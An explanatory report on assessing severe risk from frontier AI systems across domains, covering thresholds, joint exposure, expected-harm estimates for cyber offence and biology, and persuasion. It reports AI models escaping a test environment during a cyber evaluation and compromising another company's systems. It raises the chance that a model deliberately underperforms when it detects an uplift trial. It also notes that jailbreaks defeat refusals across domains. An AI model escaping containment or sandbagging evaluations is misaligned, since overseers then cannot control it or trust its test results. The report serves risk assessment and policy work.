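# Measuring severe risk from one AI system across several harm domains

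## What it means for one AI system to pose severe harm in several domains

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available, together with the tools and safeguards its developer releases with it. "General-purpose" means that one model can perform a wide variety of tasks, from writing software to answering questions about virology. Some of these abilities could help someone do great damage. Since late 2023, developers have therefore published safety frameworks, documents that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a document, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

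### Domains and thresholds

Developers and outside institutes usually assess one harm domain, or class of severe harm, at a time, such as cyber offence or biological weapons. The lists of domains differ. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body, describes a consensus forming around three: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour, which includes systems that pursue aims their makers never intended. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has four. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) lists them as CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which the Code uses to mean strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations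 or important decision-makers. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, also tracks four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

Whether a model poses severe harm in several domains depends on how the domains are divided. For example, a model that could help with both a pathogen and a nerve agent would pose severe harm in two domains on Concordia's list but only one on the European list.

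Whether a system poses severe harm in several domains also depends on what counts as severe. A system's exposure in a domain is the potential for severe harm it creates there under stated conditions of access and safeguards. The domain threshold is the level above which that exposure counts as severe. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that California and New York require companies to mitigate risks that materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. The British government's National Risk Register reserves "catastrophic" for events with more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophe. An attack that killed 200 people would meet the American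 standard but fall well short of the other two. Developers seldom test against such figures directly. They set a level of ability in each domain that could lead to harm on that scale, and estimates of expected harm can connect that level to the figures.

### Capability, exposure and realised harm

An AI system can have a dangerous capability without anyone being harmed. Chin uses terms from safety engineering to separate the steps between capability and harm. A model with CBRN capabilities is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. The release of a CBRN agent is the event, and mass injury and loss of life are the consequence. The hazard may never lead to the event, since the same knowledge of biology is also used in medical research.

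Biology shows how wide the gap between capability and exposure can be. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, sets two studies side by side. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants worked in a laboratory, and AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a task of several stages. Both studies measure uplift, which is the increase in what a person can do with the AI system compared with what they could do without it. Somebody who had read only about the written protocols would nevertheless put the exposure a good deal higher than somebody who had read only about the laboratory. (The laboratory trial used models of mid-2025, so it bears only weakly on those of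 late 2026.)

Uplift also depends on who receives it. A novice with excellent written guidance still lacks a laboratory, materials and practical skill, while a well-equipped organisation has all of these and may have lacked only the advice. CSIS compares an actor's resources to a ladder with some rungs already in place, and AI to a supply of further rungs. On this view, a finding of severe risk in biology is incomplete until the assessor specifies which actors it applies to.

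The release condition, meaning how a developer makes a system available, matters just as much. The Frontier Model Forum therefore separates two kinds of threshold. An enabling capability threshold marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the model were released without additional safeguards. An acceptable deployment threshold marks whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Under its framework, for example, Meta considers whether the proposed deployment is closed, limited, or with open weights, which anyone may download. A model could cross the capability thresholds for both cyber offence and biology while its safeguards keep exposure low in both domains, or in only one. Much of the confusion in comparing published results comes from the phrase "crossed the threshold", which can refer to either kind.

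Realised harm is damage that has already occurred. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The harm came from OpenAI's own testing rather than customers' use, so keeping a system in-house does not eliminate exposure to harm.

Records of such events are a poor guide to exposure. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that many incident databases rely on voluntary reports and may favour events that drew public attention over those that were most probable or most severe. The way researchers code incidents also limits the records. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, assigns each incident to the first layer at which harm arose, such as the system's own outputs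 or people's use of it. This rule is sensible for counting where harms begin, but it counts an incident only once even if the harm spread from one layer to another. For some domains, there may be little to record. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that some emerging risks already have documented harms, while others remain uncertain but could be severe.

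### Three meanings of "simultaneous"

The claim that one AI system poses severe harm in several domains at once can mean three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Posing severe harm in several domains can mean that a system crosses its thresholds in two or more domains, which is called joint exposure. A system can have joint exposure under a given release condition even if nothing has gone wrong. To establish it, an assessor needs a result in every domain for the same version of the system, with the same safeguards and the same kind of access. A cyber result for the model without its filters cannot be combined with a biology result for the model with them to show joint exposure.

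It can also mean that a single chain of events draws on several domains. Ziosi and colleagues sketch a criminal group with moderate resources that attacks small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, using AI to harvest the firms' email addresses, generate the malware and write convincing phishing messages. The malware falls under cyber offence, and the messages arguably fall under manipulation. To assess such a case, an analyst needs a scenario broken into steps, the chance of success at each step with and without AI, and some idea of how success at one step affects the next. The system need not cross a threshold in either domain, because adequate malware and adequate phishing messages may together achieve what neither would alone.

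It can also mean that separate harms fall within the same period. For example, someone might attack a power grid in March and people with no connection to them might release a toxin in October, both with help from the same system. The relevant data are records with dates that show how often harm occurs in each domain, whether bad years in one tend to be bad years in the other, and whether the same system contributed to both. For the most severe harms, these records are sparse or missing, so estimates have to rely on models and expert judgement.

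Joint exposure is the most tractable of the three, because tests before release already produce much of what it requires.

### What separate totals leave open

Suppose evaluators test ten hypothetical models. Four cross the threshold for cyber offence, and four cross the threshold for biological weapons. Based on these totals alone, anywhere from zero to four models could cross both.

| Cross both | Cyber only | Biology only | Neither | At least one |
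|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

In general, if *a* of *n* models cross one threshold and *b* cross the other, the overlap is at least *a* + *b* − *n* (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. The totals are informative only when they are large. If seven of the ten models had crossed each threshold, at least four would have crossed both.

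The overlap between the two domains has to be measured directly. Assuming that the domains are unrelated would give an average overlap of 4 × 4 ÷ 10, or 1.6 models, but there is little reason to believe they are. A more capable model tends to be better at many things, which raises the overlap. But CSIS argues that models do not become more dangerous evenly across domains. Cyber operations take place entirely online, and training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding, whereas a pathogen still requires materials and a laboratory.

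Averaging over domains also loses this information. Emmerson and colleagues built the Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard that grades 18 models using 19 benchmarks, with scores up to 100 and higher scores meaning safer. When results are grouped by company, xAI and Z.ai have nearly the same overall score, at 59.6 and 59.3. But xAI scores higher on cyber offence, with 71.2 against 61.1, and lower on harmful manipulation, with 41.4 against 48.1. If the minimum acceptable score were 45, an arbitrary figure used only for illustration, xAI would fall below it in one domain and Z.ai in none. The dashboard also has a worst-case view, in which scores drop by 14 to 37 points. This view takes the lowest score for each test item across rewordings and simulated scenarios and then averages those scores, so it does not identify the worst domain or count how many domains score badly.

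A count of AI systems that pose severe harm in several domains should begin with system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's safety tests. Each card covers one model and several domains. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for instance, has separate headings for biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anyone could go through ten such cards and count, which would supply at least some of the missing information.

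The entries may not mean the same thing from card to card, because companies measure added risk against different baselines. The Frontier Model Forum reports that Anthropic compared its models, before safeguards, with the state of the world in 2023, while Meta asked whether a model enables outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, do not. Two equally capable models could therefore fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Some tests are also inconclusive. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It is unclear whether such a model has crossed the threshold. If two of the ten models cross both thresholds and a third crosses the cyber threshold but has an undetermined result in biology, the overlap could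 be two or three models, and counting more carefully would not settle which.

### Whether the overlap matters

Severe harm in several domains matters partly because the domains may share safeguards. A jailbreak, an input that tricks a model into complying with requests it would otherwise refuse, can work for harmful requests on any subject. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven developers. If a single refusal mechanism covers both cyber offence and biology, a jailbreak that defeats it gives users access to harmful help in both. How often this happens depends on the design, since a dedicated biology filter might well keep working after the model's general refusals have failed.

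Theft is a clearer reason to care whether the same model has both cyber and biological capabilities. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, carry all of its abilities in one set of files. Whoever copies them gets both capabilities, without the filters that the developer runs around the model. METR (2025), in the March edition of its survey, noted that every policy it had studied commits the developer to securing the weights of models with more concerning capabilities. A thief who wants both capabilities has to succeed twice if the four cyber models and the four biology models are eight different models, but only once if they are the same four. Combined misuse is another reason to care about overlap, though a weaker one than it looks, since an attacker can use two systems.

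An obvious objection to measuring risk across several domains is that severe harm in one domain is enough to make a system unacceptable. A system that could help kill thousands of people with a pathogen is intolerable even if it is bad at hacking. If a developer's rule is to hold back any system with unacceptable risk in any domain, then the first domain to cross that threshold settles the decision, and counting the others doesn't change it.

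With the totals in the table fixed, more overlap means fewer dangerous systems. Eight models need strict safeguards when the overlap is zero, and four when it is complete. An attacker who wants help only with cyber offence has four models to choose from either way. So overlap adds danger only where the domains share something that can fail or be exploited together, such as a filter, a set of weights or a plan of attack. Otherwise, concentrating the dangerous capabilities in fewer systems might make safeguarding easier.

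A model that crosses thresholds in two domains may not give both capabilities to any one person. This could happen if its biology result holds for trained staff with a laboratory and its cyber result holds for novices. Measuring single systems also cannot detect what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", in which many models each add too little risk to cross a threshold but the total still rises.

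### The state of the subject

As of late 2026, there is no standard procedure called "joint exposure assessment", and no published method under another name appears to serve the same purpose. The closest are the Systemic Risk Index and Concordia AI's monitoring platform, which tracks models from 15 developers. Both bring together several domains for many models. Developers still assess each threat separately. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, has separate thresholds for automating AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

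Established practice provides tests and thresholds for single domains, but rules for counting across domains have to be borrowed, chiefly from poverty measurement, where statisticians have long had to decide how many deprivations make a household poor. Reliability engineering and insurance provide the tools for harms that occur together. Some of this borrowing has already begun. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) adapts an engineering method for estimating the chance of accidents, and warns that interactions between AI systems can produce risks that are hard to predict by studying each system alone. "Joint exposure" is a working term with no formal status in any law or standard, and the ten models are only an illustration.

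Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the field stage by stage and found that developers' frameworks set out decisions on individual risks, while the aggregation of several risks is "often absent or left implicit". They list the criteria for judging a system's risks as a whole among the open problems. They say it is unclear even whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

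## Setting a threshold from expected harm in cyber offence and biology

A risk threshold sets a maximum likelihood for harm of a given size. A capability threshold limits what a model can do before the developer must add safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of a risk threshold: the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. A matching capability threshold might be the ability to break into a company's network without human help.

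Older industries commonly use risk thresholds. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Estimates of the risk from AI are far less reliable, so Koessler and colleagues advise companies against basing decisions mainly on them.

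Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then builds a risk model, which traces the paths from an AI model's abilities to harm, and looks for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would pass the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold the company tests for. The advantage is that somebody has to specify what harm the capability threshold should prevent. But the uncertainty of the risk estimate carries over into the choice of capability threshold, where outsiders are less likely to notice it. Koessler and colleagues add that numerical limits give companies a reason to produce low estimates, and that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to choose the limits.

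### How the companies word their thresholds

The table summarises three developers' wording. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about.

| Threshold | Cyber offence | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats |
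| OpenAI, Critical | Develops zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a threat without human intervention |
| Google DeepMind | Gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
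| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | None; Anthropic dropped the category in February 2026 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | None | Substitutes for scarce specialists, so that a well-resourced team could develop novel weapons with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse |

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reproduces Google DeepMind's wording from September 2025. In April 2026 the company added "tracked" levels for CBRN, which cover significant risks that may appear at lower capability levels.

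OpenAI's thresholds are based on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depend on how much harm would follow. Suppose a model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended firms, but the firms use similar models to find and fix their vulnerabilities first. The model has crossed OpenAI's High threshold for cyber offence but perhaps not Google DeepMind's, because it may have added little expected harm. For biology, OpenAI also uses a different baseline from Anthropic, comparing its models with the tools available in 2021 rather than those of 2023.

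Two releases in April 2026 show that how a model is handled can depend heavily on which company developed it. Evaluators tested both models on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI classed it as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so the result triggered no requirements under its policy.

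A company can also change its own threshold. In April 2026, a model met Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if it could "significantly help" threat actors. Anthropic conceded that, read literally, this described many existing models. Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model meets the threshold if it can stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, for example a few hundred people. The same model could therefore meet the April threshold but not the July one.

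OpenAI has published two harm figures for much the same capabilities. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, refers to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The dollar figures differ by a factor of at least a hundred, but both documents use almost the same wording for the upper cyber threshold and for the threshold for helping novices with biological weapons. This suggests that OpenAI did not derive the thresholds from either figure.

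More changes are likely, because OpenAI announced on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise the framework. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which the company published on 7 August, still used the Critical wording in the table.

### Calculating expected harm

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* is an attempt to connect thresholds to harm, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. It uses a six-step method from *A methodology for quantitative AI risk modeling* (2025), by Murray, Barrett and colleagues. An analyst defines scenarios, models how each leads to harm, estimates the harm without AI, chooses measurable indicators of AI capability, estimates how much AI adds, and combines the results.

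The calculation divides cyber harm into pathways, each of which is one kind of attack by one kind of attacker. For each pathway:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

The harm due to AI is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed over all pathways. AI can increase any of the three terms, by bringing in more attackers, making each attempt more likely to succeed, or making each success more damaging.

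The paper analyses ten pathways for a model that is as capable as Claude Mythos Preview and available to anyone through a public interface. The table shows five of them in full.

| Pathway | Attempts without AI | Success rate | Harm per success | Baseline harm | Extra attempts with AI | Their success rate | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | $80bn | 16 million | 12% | $19.2bn |
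| Business email fraud | 2 million | 17% | $250,000 | $85bn | 300,000 | 20% | $15bn |
| Ransomware against large firms | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | $100bn | 5,000 | 60% | $12bn |
| Supply-chain compromise | 700 | 10% | $500 million | $35bn | 35 | 1% | $0.18bn |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 10% | $3 billion | $18bn | 1.2 | 0.2% | $0.01bn |
| Five other pathways | | | | $182bn | | | $21.5bn |
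| Total | | | | $500bn | | | $67.9bn |

In the ransomware row, for example, AI adds 5,000 attempts a year. If 60% succeed and each success costs $4 million, the added harm is $12 billion a year.

The success rates in the last two pathways fall sharply because AI is assumed to draw less skilled people into difficult attacks, where most of them fail.

The table simplifies the subtraction by counting only the extra attempts and assuming that existing attacks stay the same, so the baseline cancels out. The general formula also accounts for AI helping existing attackers. If 60% of all ransomware attempts against large firms succeeded, the annual harm would be 55,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $132 billion. Subtracting the $100 billion baseline leaves $32 billion, rather than the table's $12 billion. Six of the ten pathways have a higher success rate with AI, and applying that rate to existing attackers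 in all six would more than double the total, from $67.9 billion to about $164 billion.

### What the cyber figures can support

Few of these inputs are measurements. The $500 billion total comes from an outside estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It includes spending on defence but not the theft of intellectual property. The authors treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. They chose the number of attempts, the baseline success rates and the harm per success so that the ten rows would add up to $500 billion, and they also chose how many attempts AI would add. They acknowledge that common attacks such as phishing account for most of the added harm partly because of how they allocated the baseline.

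The 60% success rate does have an experimental basis, namely the six completions in ten on the simulated network. But a simulated network is only a proxy for a real one. The authors also estimate the same success rate by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of an attack, using figures from an earlier study of ransomware:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.084

The 8.4% rate is about a seventh of the 60% in the table. At that rate, ransomware and data theft against large firms would add about $2.5 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

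The calculation also omits the use of AI for defence. Companies can use AI to filter phishing messages and patch software, and the authors believe that defenders are furthest ahead against the common attacks that account for most of the total. If defensive AI cancelled half of the added harm from those attacks, the total would fall to $43.1 billion, and if it cancelled all of it, the total would fall to $18.25 billion.

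A more serious problem for setting a threshold is that most of the total doesn't depend on the ability being tested. On these assumptions, a model that never completes the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year in expected harm by helping with phishing and other common attacks. Completing two attempts in ten raises the figure to $55.9 billion, and six in ten raises it to $67.9 billion. If the limit were $1 billion a year, even a model with no completions would exceed it almost fifty times over, so the calculation can't show which completion rate should be the threshold.

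The authors propose that developers add safeguards once a model completes the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. They base this threshold on the fact that no model had done so before 2026, not on the dollar figures. They fix the budget at 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Success rates keep rising with the budget, so a model that always fails at 100 million tokens might succeed with more.

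To prevent one lucky run from triggering the rule, the paper requires the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the success rate to exceed zero. This gives no protection, because the lower end is zero only when there are no successes. One success in ten attempts already puts it at about 0.25%. A stricter rule could require the lower end to exceed 5%, in which case six completions in ten would cross the threshold and two in ten would not. The paper considers a 5% cut-off for the success rate itself but rejects it, arguing that a specific number is harder to defend than the change from no completions to some. That is a reasonable argument for an early warning, but it is based on capability and has little to do with expected harm.

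### How release conditions change exposure

The method is more useful for comparing ways of releasing the same model. It multiplies the harm on each pathway by a factor that represents exposure relative to a public interface.

| Release condition | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8bn |
| Public interface | 1 | $67.9bn |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3bn |
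| Access for vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32bn |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01bn |

The model's capability is the same in every row. The factor depends on how many attackers can get access, how much of the capability the safeguards leave intact, how quickly attackers can use it and how often misuse escapes detection, with an allowance for leaks. It can also vary with the attacker. Vetted access is assigned a factor of 0.001 for the least skilled attackers, who would rarely pass an identity check, and 0.09 for state-level groups, which can pose as legitimate customers. Vetting is therefore least effective against state-level groups, which can do the most damage with a single success.

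These factors are guesses without sources. The conclusion about public access is fairly robust to errors in the baseline, since the added harm would still be $13.6 billion if worldwide damage were $100 billion. The conclusion about vetted access is fragile. Keeping the added harm below $1 billion requires reducing exposure to about 1.5% of that from a public interface. The assumed factors meet this limit, but real exposure a little over three times the assumed level would exceed it. The near-zero factor for internal use is also doubtful. It accounts for theft and misuse by insiders, but not for a model that attacks outside systems during its own testing, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

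Developers' policies make the same distinction between capability and exposure. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) separates inherent risk, which a model poses without safeguards, from residual risk, which remains after the company adds them. When judging residual risk, the company considers how widely it will deploy the model and what other public models can already do. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards, the added risk from Google DeepMind's model falls, even though its capability and safeguards haven't changed. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the filters that block dangerous requests, so the same model can create different exposures for different customers.

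An entry in an exposure table therefore has to state the release condition and the safeguards, and should also name the attackers and the baseline. For a hypothetical model, an entry might read: "Cyber offence: crossed. Public interface with filters; low-skilled attackers; 100 million tokens per attempt; compared with a world without generative AI." A second entry, for the same model under vetted access, might read "not crossed", but should read "undetermined" if nobody had audited the vetting.

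### The benchmark in law

California's benchmark of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, applies to a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is an annual total. Most of that total comes from common attacks, such as phishing and email fraud, which the paper assumes cost between $10,000 and $550,000 each. A million such attacks would not count as a single incident under the law. The paper acknowledges this mismatch and uses $1 billion only as a rough reference.

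A closer comparison would be based on how often AI causes a single incident that large. Only two of the ten pathways have an average harm above $1 billion: disruption of critical infrastructure and strategic compromise on a national scale. The paper estimates that AI adds 1.2 infrastructure attempts a year, with a success rate of 0.2%, and 0.24 strategic compromise attempts, with a success rate of 0.1%. That makes 0.0026 successful attacks a year, or about one every 380 years. This probably understates the frequency, because some incidents in other pathways cause far more harm than average. The same figures imply one additional supply-chain compromise about every three years, at an average cost of $500 million, and some of those might well exceed $1 billion. Even so, this result is very different from exceeding the benchmark 68 times over.

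For biology, the statutory benchmark is much stricter than the companies' highest thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, and Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning rather than any specific statutory definition. The biological threshold the authors intend is also for mass-casualty attacks, and they accept that it would miss smaller attacks that the law covers.

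### Why biology yields no number

The formula for biology is the same, except that casualties replace dollars. An attack has six stages: planning, acquiring the agent, enhancing it, preparing it for use, delivering it and evading detection. If every stage is necessary, the probability of success is the product of the probabilities of completing each stage, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones.

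An attack must succeed at every stage, which limits how much AI can achieve by helping at one. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting the planning right and a 1% chance of completing everything after that, for an overall chance of 0.5%. Perfect advice on planning would at most double the overall chance, to 1%. Since several of the later stages require materials or practical skill, large gains on written tests may have little effect on the risk of an attack.

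That reassurance is weaker if an attacker has several ways of completing a stage. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, so an analyst who counted only one would underestimate the risk. The physical barriers may also weaken as AI tools for designing biological agents and automating laboratories improve, so the authors regard the protection as temporary and in need of monitoring.

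To turn this structure into expected harm, an analyst needs numbers for attempts, success and casualties, and the historical record provides almost none. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the estimated modern rate of successful ones is effectively zero. Suppose there were one serious attempt a year and a success would kill 10,000 people. With a one-in-100,000 chance of success, the expected harm would be 0.1 deaths a year. With a one-in-100 chance, it would be 100. The analyst has no past attacks to check either estimate against. In cyber offence, an analyst can at least check a guess about how often phishing succeeds against real data.

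Tests of AI models don't fill the gap. The best models score about 52% on a test of practical virology, compared with about 22% for human experts, but the test covers only part of the chain. Anthropic's uplift trials cover more of it. Scores for written protocols were 1.82 times higher with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times higher with Claude Opus 4.5, just short of the company's warning level of 2. The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and reported no confidence intervals, so the apparent trend might be noise. A model might also detect that it is in a trial and deliberately underperform. No known biological test covers the whole chain, has independent validation and still leaves room for better models to score higher.

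An alternative is to ask experts how much AI improves the chance of success at each stage, then run many simulations that include the experts' uncertainty. A model might cross the threshold if it doubled the overall probability of success at the 90th percentile of the simulations, provided that the improvement came from the stages that currently limit attackers. The experts would need to include people who know biological weapons and defences as well as biology. Nobody has yet published the estimates this would require. Even a reliable ratio would not give expected harm, because doubling a one-in-a-million chance adds much less risk than doubling a one-in-a-hundred chance.

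### Whether expected harm makes domains comparable

Expected harm gives cyber offence and biology the same formula, which makes it easier to see what is missing in each. Comparing their results also requires deciding how many dollars of damage equal a death, and existing benchmarks suggest different answers. Treating 50 deaths as equivalent to $1 billion in damage values each death at $20 million. OpenAI's "thousands" of deaths and "hundreds of billions" of dollars imply a value nearer $100 million. Neither document presents its figures as an exchange rate, but if an analyst used them that way, the choice of benchmark could change the seriousness of biology relative to cyber offence by a factor of five.

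An average also doesn't show how harm is distributed. An expected 100 deaths a year could mean 100 deaths every year, or a 1% chance each year of 10,000 deaths. An insurer or a government would prepare differently for each. Koessler and colleagues note that other industries more often set risk thresholds using several pairs of likelihood and severity than a single pair, which preserves this difference.

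For AI systems that automate AI research, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a threshold based on the rate of progress instead of expected harm, because no single pathway leads from faster research to damage. The threshold is a rate five times the historical trend for at least three months.

A more promising common measure is the probability that a system contributes to at least one incident a year above the statutory benchmark. An incident can meet the benchmark through either deaths or damage, so analysts would not have to convert one into the other. Small frauds would not count, however many there were. The cyber figures already allow a crude estimate, though analysts would need a range of possible harms for each pathway rather than an average. For biology, they would need to predict only whether an attack would pass the benchmark, not exactly how many people it would kill. Experts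 would still have to estimate the number of attempts and their chance of success.

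## Setting a threshold where none is agreed, as in persuasion

Companies disagree about where to set thresholds for cyber offence and biology, but they have set hardly any for persuasion. The European Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation as one of its four risks. Google DeepMind has only a provisional threshold for it, and OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025. Researchers have run many randomised controlled experiments on AI persuasion, involving thousands of people, but they have not agreed on how large an effect would be severe.

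### Why persuasion resists a threshold

Persuasion may have little effect on any one person and still matter across a population. Suppose 50 million people discuss an election with a chatbot, and it changes the vote of one in every 1,000. Those 50,000 votes could decide a close race. An experiment would almost certainly miss this effect. If voters would otherwise split evenly, a simple comparison of two groups would need about 3.9 million people in each for an 80% chance of detecting it. The smallest effect a laboratory can detect may therefore be far larger than the smallest effect that matters.

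Adding up individual effects can also exaggerate the danger. Rival campaigns might use equally persuasive systems and cancel out much of each other's influence, or AI might replace misleading advertising that people would have seen anyway. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that estimating an effect on society from the effect of one conversation requires knowing what AI persuasion displaces.

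Legitimate and harmful persuasion also use the same skills. A doctor persuading a patient to get vaccinated and a fraudster selling the patient a worthless cure may both explain clearly, anticipate objections and quote figures. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts and lets them weigh the evidence, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens their ability to reason. The distinction is sensible, but a measured change of opinion could come from either, so Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy".

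Harm from persuasion is also diffuse. Many influences act at once on a population that slowly loses trust in vaccines and, unlike a poisoning, the harm has no clear date or easily identified victims. The distrust might eventually kill thousands of people without any one incident meeting California's benchmark. Expected harm is no easier to calculate, because the formula needs a figure for harm per success, and there is no accepted figure for the harm of a changed opinion.

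Finally, people whose opinions change in a laboratory may not act differently. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, and in which information-dense conversations did less to prompt political action. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) gives a similar warning about Google DeepMind's own experiments.

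### How three developers treat persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN threats and model autonomy, with risk levels from low to critical. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the framework covers only risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion does not fit it. OpenAI also said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on tracing the origin of AI-generated content. According to I-COM's *OpenAI*, a short news item, the company relies instead on terms of service that restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and looks for violations after release.

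OpenAI's first reason depends heavily on its definition of severe harm. A harm that consists mainly of distorted public decisions, rather than casualties or economic damage, will not qualify as severe, almost regardless of its size. The second reason concerns who should respond. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted by Fortune (2025), suggested that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue. Leaving it to society and regulators may well be right, but that does not show that exposure is low.

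Anthropic has no threshold for persuasion either. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy acknowledged the potential risks of highly persuasive models, but said the capability was not yet understood well enough to include in the company's commitments.

Google DeepMind does have a threshold. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts and this would reasonably lead to additional expected harm at severe scale. The company calls the threshold exploratory and the research "nascent", and says it may change the threshold substantially. It recommends protecting the weights of such a model against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, but argues against stronger security because harm from manipulation would develop slowly and society could defend itself. This argument is close to OpenAI's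 second reason, although Google DeepMind kept the domain in its framework.

Because the definition gives no number for "substantially", two assessors could accept it and still reach opposite conclusions from the same experiment.

### Experiments with people

Hackenburg and colleagues, a team mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI system or a human. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political subject. The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to persuade by providing information.

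The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best in most groups could win £1,000. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policy issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Most later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could argue with the AI system and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations.

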